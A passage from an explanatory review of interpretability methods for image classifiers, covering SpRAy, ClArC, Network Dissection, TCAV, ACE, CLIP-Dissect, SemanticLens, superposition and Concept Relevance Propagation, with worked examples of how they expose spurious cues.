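| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 98/2 | 20.0% and 58.3% |
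| | | 50/2 | No usable labels |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 98/2 | 72.7%, for one class only |
| | | 50/2 | 81.8% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 98/2 and 50/2 | No usable labels |
| Early or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | Original data | 76.1% and 63.4% |

The 20 percent for smiling means that SpRAy put 30 pictures in a group that should have had ten, and only six of them belonged there. The much higher scores for the large groups are misleading. In the same class, 99.1 percent of the pictures SpRAy put in the large group belonged there, but putting every picture in that group would have scored 98 percent.

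SpRAy also had difficulty with large groups. In the 50/2 version of the tissue task, half of one class came from each hospital, so both groups were large. SpRAy's labels for them were only 71.3 and 64.5 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The colour difference between the hospitals is often subtle.

The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender, since SpRAy's original success was finding a watermark. But the watermark in the horse pictures was either present or absent, while here every face had one and only its opacity varied, on a continuous scale. The mark was also small and could blend into the background.

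Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They also tried many settings, and the choice of layer mattered most. Background brightness was clearest at a middle layer, while the more complex cues usually needed one of the last layers. This fits the idea that simple cues separate earlier in a network. Heatmaps that were easy to read did not necessarily give good clusters.

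The researchers also knew which cue they were looking for. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge would have arrived at the same clusters.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed accidental cues that the networks really used, but the researchers did not test this. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image. The bar came from one hospital's pictures and happened to appear in only one class. In the blond hair task, SpRAy often grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender. Such clusters could help someone find unknown faults, but they get in the way when someone needs labels for a particular cue.

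### How label errors affect the repair

Delzer and Bender then repaired the networks, once with the true group labels and once with SpRAy's. The next table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across the four combinations of class and cue. It covers projective ClArC with some further training, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which needs no group labels.

| Task | Before repair | Projective ClArC, true labels | Projective ClArC, SpRAy labels | Counterfactual method |
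|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 98/2 | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 94.5 |
| Square, 50/2 | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, 98/2 | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, 50/2 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

Projective ClArC helped in all five reported cases, even with poor labels. But the researchers tried nine datasets and left out the four for which SpRAy gave no adequate labels, so the table overstates how useful SpRAy was overall.

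Another version of ClArC, which penalises a network during training for sensitivity to the cue, was less dependable. On the follicles it reached 79.8 percent with the true labels but 68.8 percent with SpRAy's labels, which is worse than no repair.

Not all of the differences come from the labels. For the 98/2 squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet this second version of ClArC scored 86.8 percent with SpRAy's labels and 79.6 percent with the true ones. The researchers chose settings by their accuracy on the validation set, where each small group had only two pictures, so a setting could be chosen largely by luck.

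The counterfactual method did best in four of the five cases. It alters each picture until the network's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the picture really belongs to the other class. If it doesn't, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. In this study, the expert was another network that the researchers had trained on balanced data. The method avoids group labels, but it needs reliable judgements on thousands of altered pictures, as well as much more computation.

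### Medical images

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* describes a way to get more out of a small or imperfect cluster. The cluster only has to supply a few starting examples, from which the procedure calculates a direction for the cue. It then gives every picture in the dataset a score:

$$s(x) = v^\top a(x)$$

Here *a(x)* is the picture's list of activations and *v* is the direction. A person looks through the highest-scoring pictures, corrects their labels, and recalculates the direction from the corrected set. Repeating this can turn a few examples into a much larger collection without anyone looking at every picture. The researchers used the approach on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The cues included rulers, plasters and pacemakers. The approach still requires a cluster that somebody has recognised as a problem, so it would not have helped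 with the blond hair task.

In medicine it can also be hard to tell whether a cue is a fault. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* examined 990 brain scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Skull-stripping, a common preparation step, deletes everything outside the brain. The researchers trained networks on eight versions of the scans, in greyscale or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds, each with and without the skull. The black-and-white versions keep shapes but remove tissue texture.

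On greyscale scans, accuracy was 81.6 percent with the skull removed and 71.1 percent with it left in. Converting the skull-stripped scans to black and white left accuracy between 78.1 and 81.6 percent, so the networks evidently needed very little texture. Most of the relevance in the heatmaps lay along the edge of the brain, which skull-stripping turns into a sharp outline.

The study calls this a Clever Hans effect, but that is debatable because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and brain volume is an established marker of the disease.

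The results on scans from the researchers' own region in Austria are more worrying. The greyscale network trained on scans without the skull fell to 72.9 percent, while the one trained with the skull stayed at about the same level, 72.3 percent. One black-and-white network trained without the skull dropped from 79.6 to 52.2 percent, close to guessing. But the matching network trained with the skull fell almost as far, from 72.7 to 51.9 percent, so skull-stripping can't be the whole explanation.

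The researchers also clustered the heatmaps with SpRAy. Of the three networks they compared most closely, only one, trained on black-and-white scans that included the skull, had clusters that matched the division between patients and healthy people. In one of those clusters, some of the relevance for Alzheimer's disease lay on the skull itself, an unexpected strategy that would be worth investigating. But the evidence that the networks relied on the brain's outline came from comparing the eight versions of the scans and their average heatmaps, not from the clusters.

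## How can parts of a network be matched to human concepts?

Clustering groups similar heatmaps, but a person still has to work out what the pictures in each cluster have in common. The other early kind of meta-explanation starts inside the network, either naming individual channels or measuring how a class score responds to a concept the user has chosen.

### Comparing a channel with labelled pictures

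If a channel detects lamps, its output map should be high on lamps and low elsewhere, so it can be tested on pictures in which people have outlined the lamps. Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran this test in *Network Dissection* (2017) for every channel and a long list of concepts. They merged several labelled datasets into one, called Broden, which covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. (A table in the paper lists 1,376 concepts, while a caption mentions 1,197.) Most labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

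The method runs every picture through the network and records the channel's activation at each position. It sets a threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed, enlarges each activation map to the size of its picture, and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares the marked pixels with the labelled ones, using a score called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

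Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that channel *k* marks in picture *x*, and $L_c(x)$ is the set that people labelled with concept *c*. Suppose the channel marks 400 pixels, the concept covers 500, and 200 pixels are in both sets. Together the sets cover 400 + 500 − 200 = 700 pixels, so the score is 200/700, or about 0.29.

Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they use the one with the highest score. This threshold is low, and in the example 35 shared pixels would be enough to pass. But a much higher threshold would rule out good detectors of concepts that cover many pixels, because each channel marks so little of the dataset. If a channel marks 0.5 percent of the pixels and a concept covers 5 percent, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues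 found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

Network Dissection used human raters to check its automatic names on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise scenes. For each channel, raters saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with an existing human description for 194 of the 256 channels. For those 194, they accepted the automatic name 71 percent of the time, while a second group of raters accepted the human description 91 percent of the time. About 138 channels, just over half of the layer, therefore had an acceptable automatic name. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37 percent of the automatic names, because Broden has too few labels for the simple patterns that channels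 detect there.

Early layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, and the last layer had more for objects and parts. Networks trained on scenes had a greater number of distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising the objects in it. A network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which is evidence that the method doesn't find concepts everywhere.

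Matching channels to concepts would mean little if channels were an arbitrary unit, and earlier research had suggested that a random mixture of channels was just as easy to interpret as a single one. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer's activations. If one channel responds to lamps and another to wheels, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with two new units, one proportional to lamps plus wheels and the other to lamps minus wheels. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's predictions stay the same, but each new unit depends on both lamps and wheels.

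When the researchers applied a random rotation to all 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Training therefore tends to line concepts up with individual channels. A channel can still match more than one concept. In another network, for example, a single channel marked both horses and dogs.

### Measuring whether a concept affects the score

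Network Dissection measures what a channel responds to, but a network can detect wheels without using them to recognise a horse. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* presents TCAV, which tests whether a concept affects the score for a class. The user defines the concept with a set of pictures, such as photographs of striped objects, and doesn't have to outline anything in them.

The method passes these pictures and a set of random ones through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector. (ClArC uses a direction of this kind to remove plasters from a network's activations.) TCAV then takes a picture of a zebra, moves its activations slightly in that direction, and measures how the zebra score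 changes:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \varepsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here *f(x)* is the picture's list of activations, *h* is the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score, and *v* is the concept activation vector, with length 1. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the score. For a picture with gradient (1, −2), the result is −1, so more stripes would lower it.

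The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which the result is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

If stripes raise the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. TCAV counts how often a concept raises the class score, not by how much, so a concept that raises it by a tiny amount in every picture gets a 1, while a concept that raises it a lot in half of the pictures and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.5.

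Like a gradient heatmap, TCAV measures how the score would change, not what contributed to it, so a zebra picture with barely visible stripes can still give a positive result.

A direction can also be meaningless, because any two sets of pictures produce one, even if both are random. The researchers therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. For zebras, a high score for "dotted" in one layer failed this test. With 500 runs, however, the test can detect very small effects, so a statistically significant concept may still matter very little. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

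Many of the results on two standard image networks were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others suggested bias, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron". For dumbbells, the researchers collected only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This supports the earlier observation that such networks associate dumbbells with the arm lifting them. In the experiment with captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers, TCAV's scores closely matched what the networks had used.

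The most practical result came from a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network also often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, which is consistent with that score, but the researchers did not test whether making the network less sensitive to these aneurysms would prevent the mistakes. A doctor shown the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. A heatmap could have shown her which parts of the eye affected the model's grade, but she would have had to identify the aneurysms herself.

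The vector represents whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the user had in mind. In one experiment, the three pictures of stripes that best matched a vector made from pictures of CEOs were all pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits. A high "CEO" score for some class might therefore reflect clothing.

### Finding concepts without a list

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that instead takes its candidate concepts from the pictures.

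ACE starts with about 50 pictures of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture, for a total of up to 7,250. The coarse segments can contain whole objects, and the fine ones contain textures. The method enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, passes it through the network and records the activations in a late layer. It then groups the segments with k-means, discards those that fit poorly into their group, and calculates a TCAV score for each group.

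Like SpRAy, ACE uses clustering, but it groups pieces of pictures by how the network represents them rather than by their position. ACE can group a wheel on the left of one photograph with a wheel on the right of another, whereas SpRAy would treat the heatmaps of the two as different.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important but the asphalt under it was not. For basketball, the most important group was players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48. ACE revealed this Clever Hans strategy without anyone having to suspect it in advance.

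They also tested whether the groups alone were enough for the network to recognise a class. For each class, they pasted segments from the four most important groups at random positions on a blank image. The network labelled more than 80 percent of these collages correctly in 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 percent in over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. Scattered pieces of jersey, for example, could be enough for "basketball". This is stronger evidence than the TCAV scores alone, because the researchers changed the input and observed the output. Removing the five most important groups from real pictures also made the network misclassify more than 80 percent of the pictures it had previously labelled correctly.

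ACE's groups are coherent, but they have no names. Thirty people tried to find the odd one out among six images, and they succeeded 99 percent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 percent of the time with concepts from Broden. When they had to describe a group in one word, only 56 percent on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These are different concepts, and if the network responds to faces, "person" would be the wrong explanation.

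### Taking names from a model that matches pictures to text

Vision-language models such as CLIP can supply the names. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to name channels without any labelled pixels. The method needs a collection of pictures, which can be unlabelled, and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each picture matches each word. The method also runs the pictures through the network under study and records each channel's average activation on each picture. It then gives each channel the word whose scores across the pictures best match the channel's activations.

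The obvious way to compare the two lists is cosine similarity, but it works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many pictures that hardly activate the channel. Oikarinen and Weng's better measures concentrate on the pictures that activate it most. In simplified form, the score for a word *t* is

$$\text{score}(t) = \log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where *B* is the set of the channel's most activating pictures, $p(t \mid B)$ is the probability that the word fits them, according to CLIP, and $p(t)$ is the average of this probability over all channels in the layer. The second term penalises words that fit almost anything.

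Suppose the word "animal" has a probability of 0.5 of fitting a channel's pictures and 0.4 of fitting other channels' pictures. For "dalmatian", the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.02. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, "animal" scores 0.2 and "dalmatian" scores 2.7, so the method chooses the more specific word, even though "animal" is more likely to fit the channel's pictures.

The last layer of a classifier provides an objective test, because each of its neurons stands for a known class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, the method named 95 percent of these neurons correctly on one set of pictures, compared with 15.9 percent for cosine similarity. On a set with no pictures of birds, it still named the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons, presumably from pictures that shared something with the bird, such as its colour or surroundings.

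Channels inside the network are harder to name. Two evaluators looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of 500 randomly chosen channels, and on average they judged 65.5 percent of the names to be good. This share ranged from about 81 percent in the first layers to 41 percent in one middle layer. In a larger study, crowd workers rated the names 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so the ratings are generous.

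When the method mislabels a channel, it tends to name an object that has a simple feature instead of the feature itself. It called one channel "zebra" when it probably detected stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detected blue. Such names could mislead someone looking for faults. For example, a network that reasonably used stripes to recognize a zebra crossing would appear to rely on zebras. Averaging the activation over the whole picture contributes to the problem because it discards the feature's position, which Network Dissection uses.

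A correct name may cover only part of what a channel does. Oikarinen and Weng sampled pictures from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of a channel's activations. The names generally fitted the top 0.1 percent well, but many pictures from the wider ranges showed quite different things. They estimated that 20 to 30 percent of the channels in the networks they studied had no simple explanation.

### Searching a network and auditing its reasons

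CLIP-Dissect names a channel but does not measure whether the channel affects a prediction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) does both, and lets users search a network as they would search a photo library.

For each channel, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most. It crops each picture to the part that the channel responds to, using Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP that can compute a heatmap for a single channel. A vision-language model then turns the crops into embeddings, and the method averages them:

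$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops for channel *k* and *F* is the vision-language model. Thirty crops per channel were enough in the ImageNet experiments. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever else happens to be in a crop. Each channel is now a point in the same space as pictures and text, so a user can type a word and find the channels closest to it. The ranking uses

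$$s(\vartheta_{\text{query}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta_k)$$

where *s* is cosine similarity and $\vartheta_{\text{empty}}$ is the embedding of a text prompt with no concept in it. If one channel has a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty prompt, its result is 0.08. A channel with 0.27 and 0.15 gets 0.12 and ranks higher, because more of its similarity is specific to watermarks.

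When Dreyer and colleagues searched a version of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for "watermark", they found channels that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a picture. Researchers had previously found such channels more or less by chance. A search for "person" returned one channel for hijabs and one for dark skin. A network may reasonably use separate channels for people who look different, but the dark-skin channel was also relevant to the class "steel drum".

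A search can also find no match. No channel matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which Dreyer and colleagues interpret as a gap in the network's knowledge that more training data might fill. Alternatively, the network might represent each breed with a combination of channels, none of which would match the breed's name by itself.

To audit a class, the user writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. For "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees, carts and Indian people. SemanticLens finds each channel's best match in both lists and uses CRP to measure how relevant the channel is to the ox score. The result shows which important channels match something valid, something spurious, or neither.

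The main advantage over TCAV is that this method also finds relevant channels that match none of the user's concepts, whereas TCAV gives no information about concepts outside the user's list. In an earlier pass through the ox class, some relevant channels matched none of the available labels. When the researchers looked at the pictures for these channels, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear with oxen in ImageNet. They could then add these to the spurious list. A person still has to inspect the pictures, but only for channels that are important and match no label.

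To test how much the spurious cues mattered, the researchers generated pictures that contained them but no ox. They then measured the probability that a random real ox picture gets a higher ox score than a random generated picture. With one cue at a time, this probability was above 0.98, so a palm tree alone, for example, rarely raised the score to the level of an ox. With an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. The cues therefore affect the score mainly in combination, and testing each one separately would have missed most of the effect.

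Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 more classes, and in every one some relevant channels matched spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This is a strict standard, since one relevant background channel is enough for a class to fail. The ox test shows that a channel can be relevant without being able to change the answer by itself, so the audit is more useful for choosing what to test than for measuring how unreliable a network is.

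The researchers also tried to repair a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They found channels for plasters, rulers and reddened skin, and removed 40 of the 512 channels in the layer before the output. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly. But when they gave pictures of other skin conditions a red tint, accuracy still dropped by more than 20 percent. Retraining the network on pictures with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints worked much better, probably because other channels, which the search had not linked to these cues, also carried information about them.

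### Does one channel stand for one concept?

The failed repair points to a weakness in most of these methods. Naming a channel works best when the channel represents only one concept and no other channel represents that concept, but either condition can fail.

In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) examined how CLIP-Dissect and a similar method link concepts to channels in ResNet-50. They found that each concept had several candidate channels, and that the best one varied from picture to picture. They proposed representing a concept by a weighted combination of channels. Compared with Broden's labels, the regions produced this way had a hit rate of 43.6 percent for objects, against 21.5 percent for the channels chosen by CLIP-Dissect. For colours, the single channels did better, with 27.0 percent against 11.4. One channel may be enough for a simple concept, while an object is more likely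 to need several.

The opposite problem is a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated concepts. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The name "cat" would fit only some of the pictures that activate it most. If the neuron were relevant to a prediction, a user would not know which meaning applied.

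One explanation for why a neuron takes part in several concepts is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this idea, called superposition, with two neurons that represent five concepts, each as a particular combination of the two activations. If the combinations are five directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, then each neuron takes part in several concepts.

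Concepts arranged this way interfere with each other. Suppose A, B and C are three neighbouring directions. If A and C are both present at full strength, their activations add up to a point exactly in the direction of B, with a length of 2 cos 72°, or about 0.62. Measuring along B therefore gives about 0.62 although B is absent, and measuring along A or C, which are present, gives only about 0.19. This arrangement works only if the concepts seldom occur together.

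Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It turns the activations *a* into a longer list *z*, in which most numbers should be zero, and then reconstructs *a* from *z*. Training minimises

$$\|a - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where each column of *W* is a direction in the layer's activations. The first term demands an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or large numbers.

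In the example with five concepts, suppose that only B is present, with a strength of 1. The autoencoder could reconstruct this with B at 1, for a penalty of 1, or with A and C at about 1.62 each, for a penalty of 3.24. The lower penalty gives the correct answer. But if A and C are both present at 1 each, the correct reconstruction has a penalty of 2, while B alone at about 0.62 has a penalty of only 0.62, so the autoencoder wrongly uses B. An autoencoder can separate concepts that rarely occur together, but the confusion remains for those that do.

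Each number in *z* can then be treated as a channel, so methods such as SemanticLens can name it, search for it and measure its relevance. But the network may not use a feature even if it looks clean. The usual summary scores for autoencoders often can't distinguish features that a network has learned to compute from structure that was already in its input.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to the activations of ordinary channels in image networks during training. The channels became clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Their measure of polysemanticity splits a channel's example pictures into two groups, adds up the embeddings in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. A channel whose examples split into cats and cars with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.8, while one whose examples split into two kinds of dog with a similarity of 0.9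 scores 0.1.

This measure agreed fairly well with human judgements, with a correlation above 0.74. It also varied widely between image networks. Small networks such as ResNet-18 tended to be more polysemantic, perhaps because they have fewer channels to share among their concepts. Vision transformers also had more polysemantic units than ResNets. Many of them lack the step that sets negative values to zero, which may let signals overlap more easily.

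In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the essay argues that the neuron detects a pointed V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train as examples, and reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

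If this is right, some units may seem polysemantic only because people sort pictures by object. SemanticLens's measure could be wrong for the same reason. A vision-language model would probably place cats far from cars, regardless of their outlines, so the neuron would get a high polysemanticity score. No name from a list of objects would describe the neuron correctly either.

The essay's percentages come from language models. They count "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to one thing with positive values and another with negative values counts as two clean poles. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according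 to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of that model's neurons. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee understanding all of it. An explanation of a channel's main function might be enough to describe a network but not to audit it, because a spurious cue could be in the part left unexplained, as with the pictures that activated CLIP-Dissect's channels less strongly.

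For image models, the essay gives reinterpreted examples such as the V-shape neuron but no count, and the percentages from language models can't replace one. Polysemanticity differs a great deal between a ResNet and a vision transformer on the same task, so there is little reason to expect a figure from Qwen3-32B to hold for either. To get a count, researchers would have to sample channels from each kind of image network, describe what each one detects, and check whether the descriptions predict its activations on new pictures. For the V-shape neuron, they would need to test pointed objects that are neither cats nor cars, as well as cats and cars with the pointed outline removed.

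## How can relevance be divided among concepts?

An ordinary heatmap adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel through different channels. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the channels separate and gives each one its own heatmap and share of the class score. Pictures from the dataset then illustrate what each channel detects.

### Following one channel down to the pixels

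CRP begins in the same way as LRP, by passing the class score back through the network as relevance. It stops at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of all the others to zero, and then continues down to the pixels. In the chosen layer, the rule becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, m_j R_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if neuron *j* belongs to the selected channel and 0 if it doesn't. Below that layer, the ordinary LRP rule applies again.

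The maps of all the channels add up to the full heatmap. The fraction in the rule depends only on activations and weights, which are the same whichever channel CRP selects, so each neuron hands down fixed proportions of whatever relevance it holds. It therefore makes no difference whether the relevance of several channels travels to the pixels together or separately:

$$\sum_c R_{p,c} = R_p$$

If every layer also conserves relevance, the pixel values in one channel's map sum to that channel's relevance in the chosen layer. With the stabilising constant ε in the denominator, the maps still add up to the full heatmap, but each loses some relevance between the chosen layer and the pixels.

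Networks such as ResNets need extra care because their shortcut connections carry both signals and relevance around certain layers. In a ResNet-34, Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer received about 52 percent of the relevance on average and another only 0.6 percent. That layer's channel maps would add up to almost nothing. The network hardly needed the layer, since average confidence stayed above 80 percent with all of its channels switched off.

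Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 10 for "dog". In the chosen layer, three channels hold all the relevance, and a person who has looked at their example pictures reads them as fur, eyes and grass. The fur channel holds 6, the eyes channel 3 and the grass channel 1. In a second picture, long grass partly covers a dog, and the same channels hold 3, 1 and 6. The table shows where the relevance ends up.

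| Picture | Channel | Head | Body | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fur | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| | Eyes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| | Grass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | All channels | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | Fur | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| | Eyes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Grass | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| | All channels | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

In the second picture, most of the score came from grass. But the totals for head, body and ground are the same in both pictures, so a reader of either heatmap would likely think the network recognised the dog itself.

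Separate totals also show how much each concept contributed, which brightness can misrepresent. If the fur channel's 6 units are spread over 6,000 pixels and the eye channel's 3 units over 100, each eye pixel is thirty times as bright as a fur pixel, although fur contributed twice as much. In Achtibat and colleagues' picture of a dog, the eye and snout dominated the ordinary heatmap, but the fur channel mattered more than the eye channel.

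The northern flicker's heatmap did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. CRP similarly found separate channels for its features: one for red spots and one for black eyes on the bird's head, two for dots on its torso, and one for stripes on its wings. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, even though the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head.

CRP can also select channels in more than one layer, which shows how the network builds a concept from simpler ones. One channel in VGG-16 responded to animals on branches. When the network recognised a bee-eater, a colourful bird, this channel's relevance came partly through lower channels for horizontal wood and partly through others for bright feathers. This breakdown holds only for that picture, since other pictures can activate the same channel in different ways.

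Two channels that respond to the same thing can still have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that reacted to buttons and keys, and whose activation maps looked partly alike. For pictures of remote controls, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the class and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. For laptops, these effects were nearly reversed. Merging the four channels into a single "button" concept would have lost the distinction the network was using.

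### Choosing pictures to illustrate a channel

A channel's heatmap doesn't say what the channel detects. The usual way to find out is to collect the pictures that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the pictures in which the channel had the most relevance, a method they call Relevance Maximization. For channel *c*, it ranks pictures by

$$T_c(x) = \sum_{i \in c} R_i(x)$$

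or by the highest single value of $R_i(x)$ in the channel.

A strong activation may contribute nothing to the network's output. For example, a neuron might output $x_1 - x_2$, or zero if the difference is negative. If $x_1$ is 10 and $x_2$ is 12 in one picture, the neuron outputs zero and passes back no relevance. If $x_1$ is 4 and $x_2$ is 1 in another, it outputs 3, and if its relevance is also 3, it passes 4 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. Ranking by activation would choose the first picture to illustrate $x_1$, although $x_1$ had no effect there through this neuron.

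Activation and relevance differed in a VGG-16 channel that responded to both cars and coarse patterns. Brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes activated it most strongly. It was most relevant to the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile, so the network seems to have used the pattern detector mainly for reptile skin. In the top alligator picture, it was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1 percent of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance picture that activated it most, it ranked 27th with 0.8 percent.

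In a network trained on birds, a channel in the first layer responded most strongly to green but was relevant mainly for yellow. Its weights favour green light and suppress blue, so it also responds to yellow, which on a screen is red and green light with no blue. Yellow feathers were evidently more useful for telling the birds apart.

Across the layers of VGG-16, the pictures selected by relevance and by activation overlapped by less than 30 percent on average when both methods ranked by the channel's sum. Relevance also gave more consistent selections. For one channel, both relevance rankings and the ranking by summed activation selected underwater and seaside scenes, while the ranking by highest single activation selected mostly the legs of long-haired dogs.

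Relevance Maximization shows only how the network has used a channel on the pictures at hand. If a channel also responds to something that seldom affects those predictions, relevance will rank those pictures low, but the response could matter on new data. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the most relevant and the most strongly activating pictures, which is sensible for anyone auditing a network, since the strongest activations can reveal what else might trigger a channel.

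Even well-chosen pictures can mislead if they contain several striking things. In one set, the channel was responding to the stripes on a bird's breast and to hair-like sparks in a picture of a drill. Achtibat and colleagues admit that a red dot on the bird's head and a separate blue spark from the drill distracted them. They now crop each picture to the part that can influence the channel, compute a CRP heatmap for the crop, and black out everything below 40 percent of the map's maximum.

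The choice of dataset also matters. When every example is a whole bird, often of the same species, a red spot and a dotted breast may appear together in all of them. Adding ImageNet pictures made these concepts easier to separate, because another object with a red spot has little else in common with the bird.

Even so, some channels remain hard to interpret. For a koala, four of the five most relevant channels lay on the animal's face, but their example pictures did not make clear what they had detected there. People also choose the names by looking at the pictures, so another viewer might choose different ones.

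### Concept atlases, and searching for a suspect channel

A concept atlas combines the channel maps into one picture. The method divides the image into superpixels and adds up each channel's relevance in every one. It then colours the superpixel according to the channel with the highest total:

$$c^*(\mathcal{P}) = \arg\max_c \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} R_{p,c}$$

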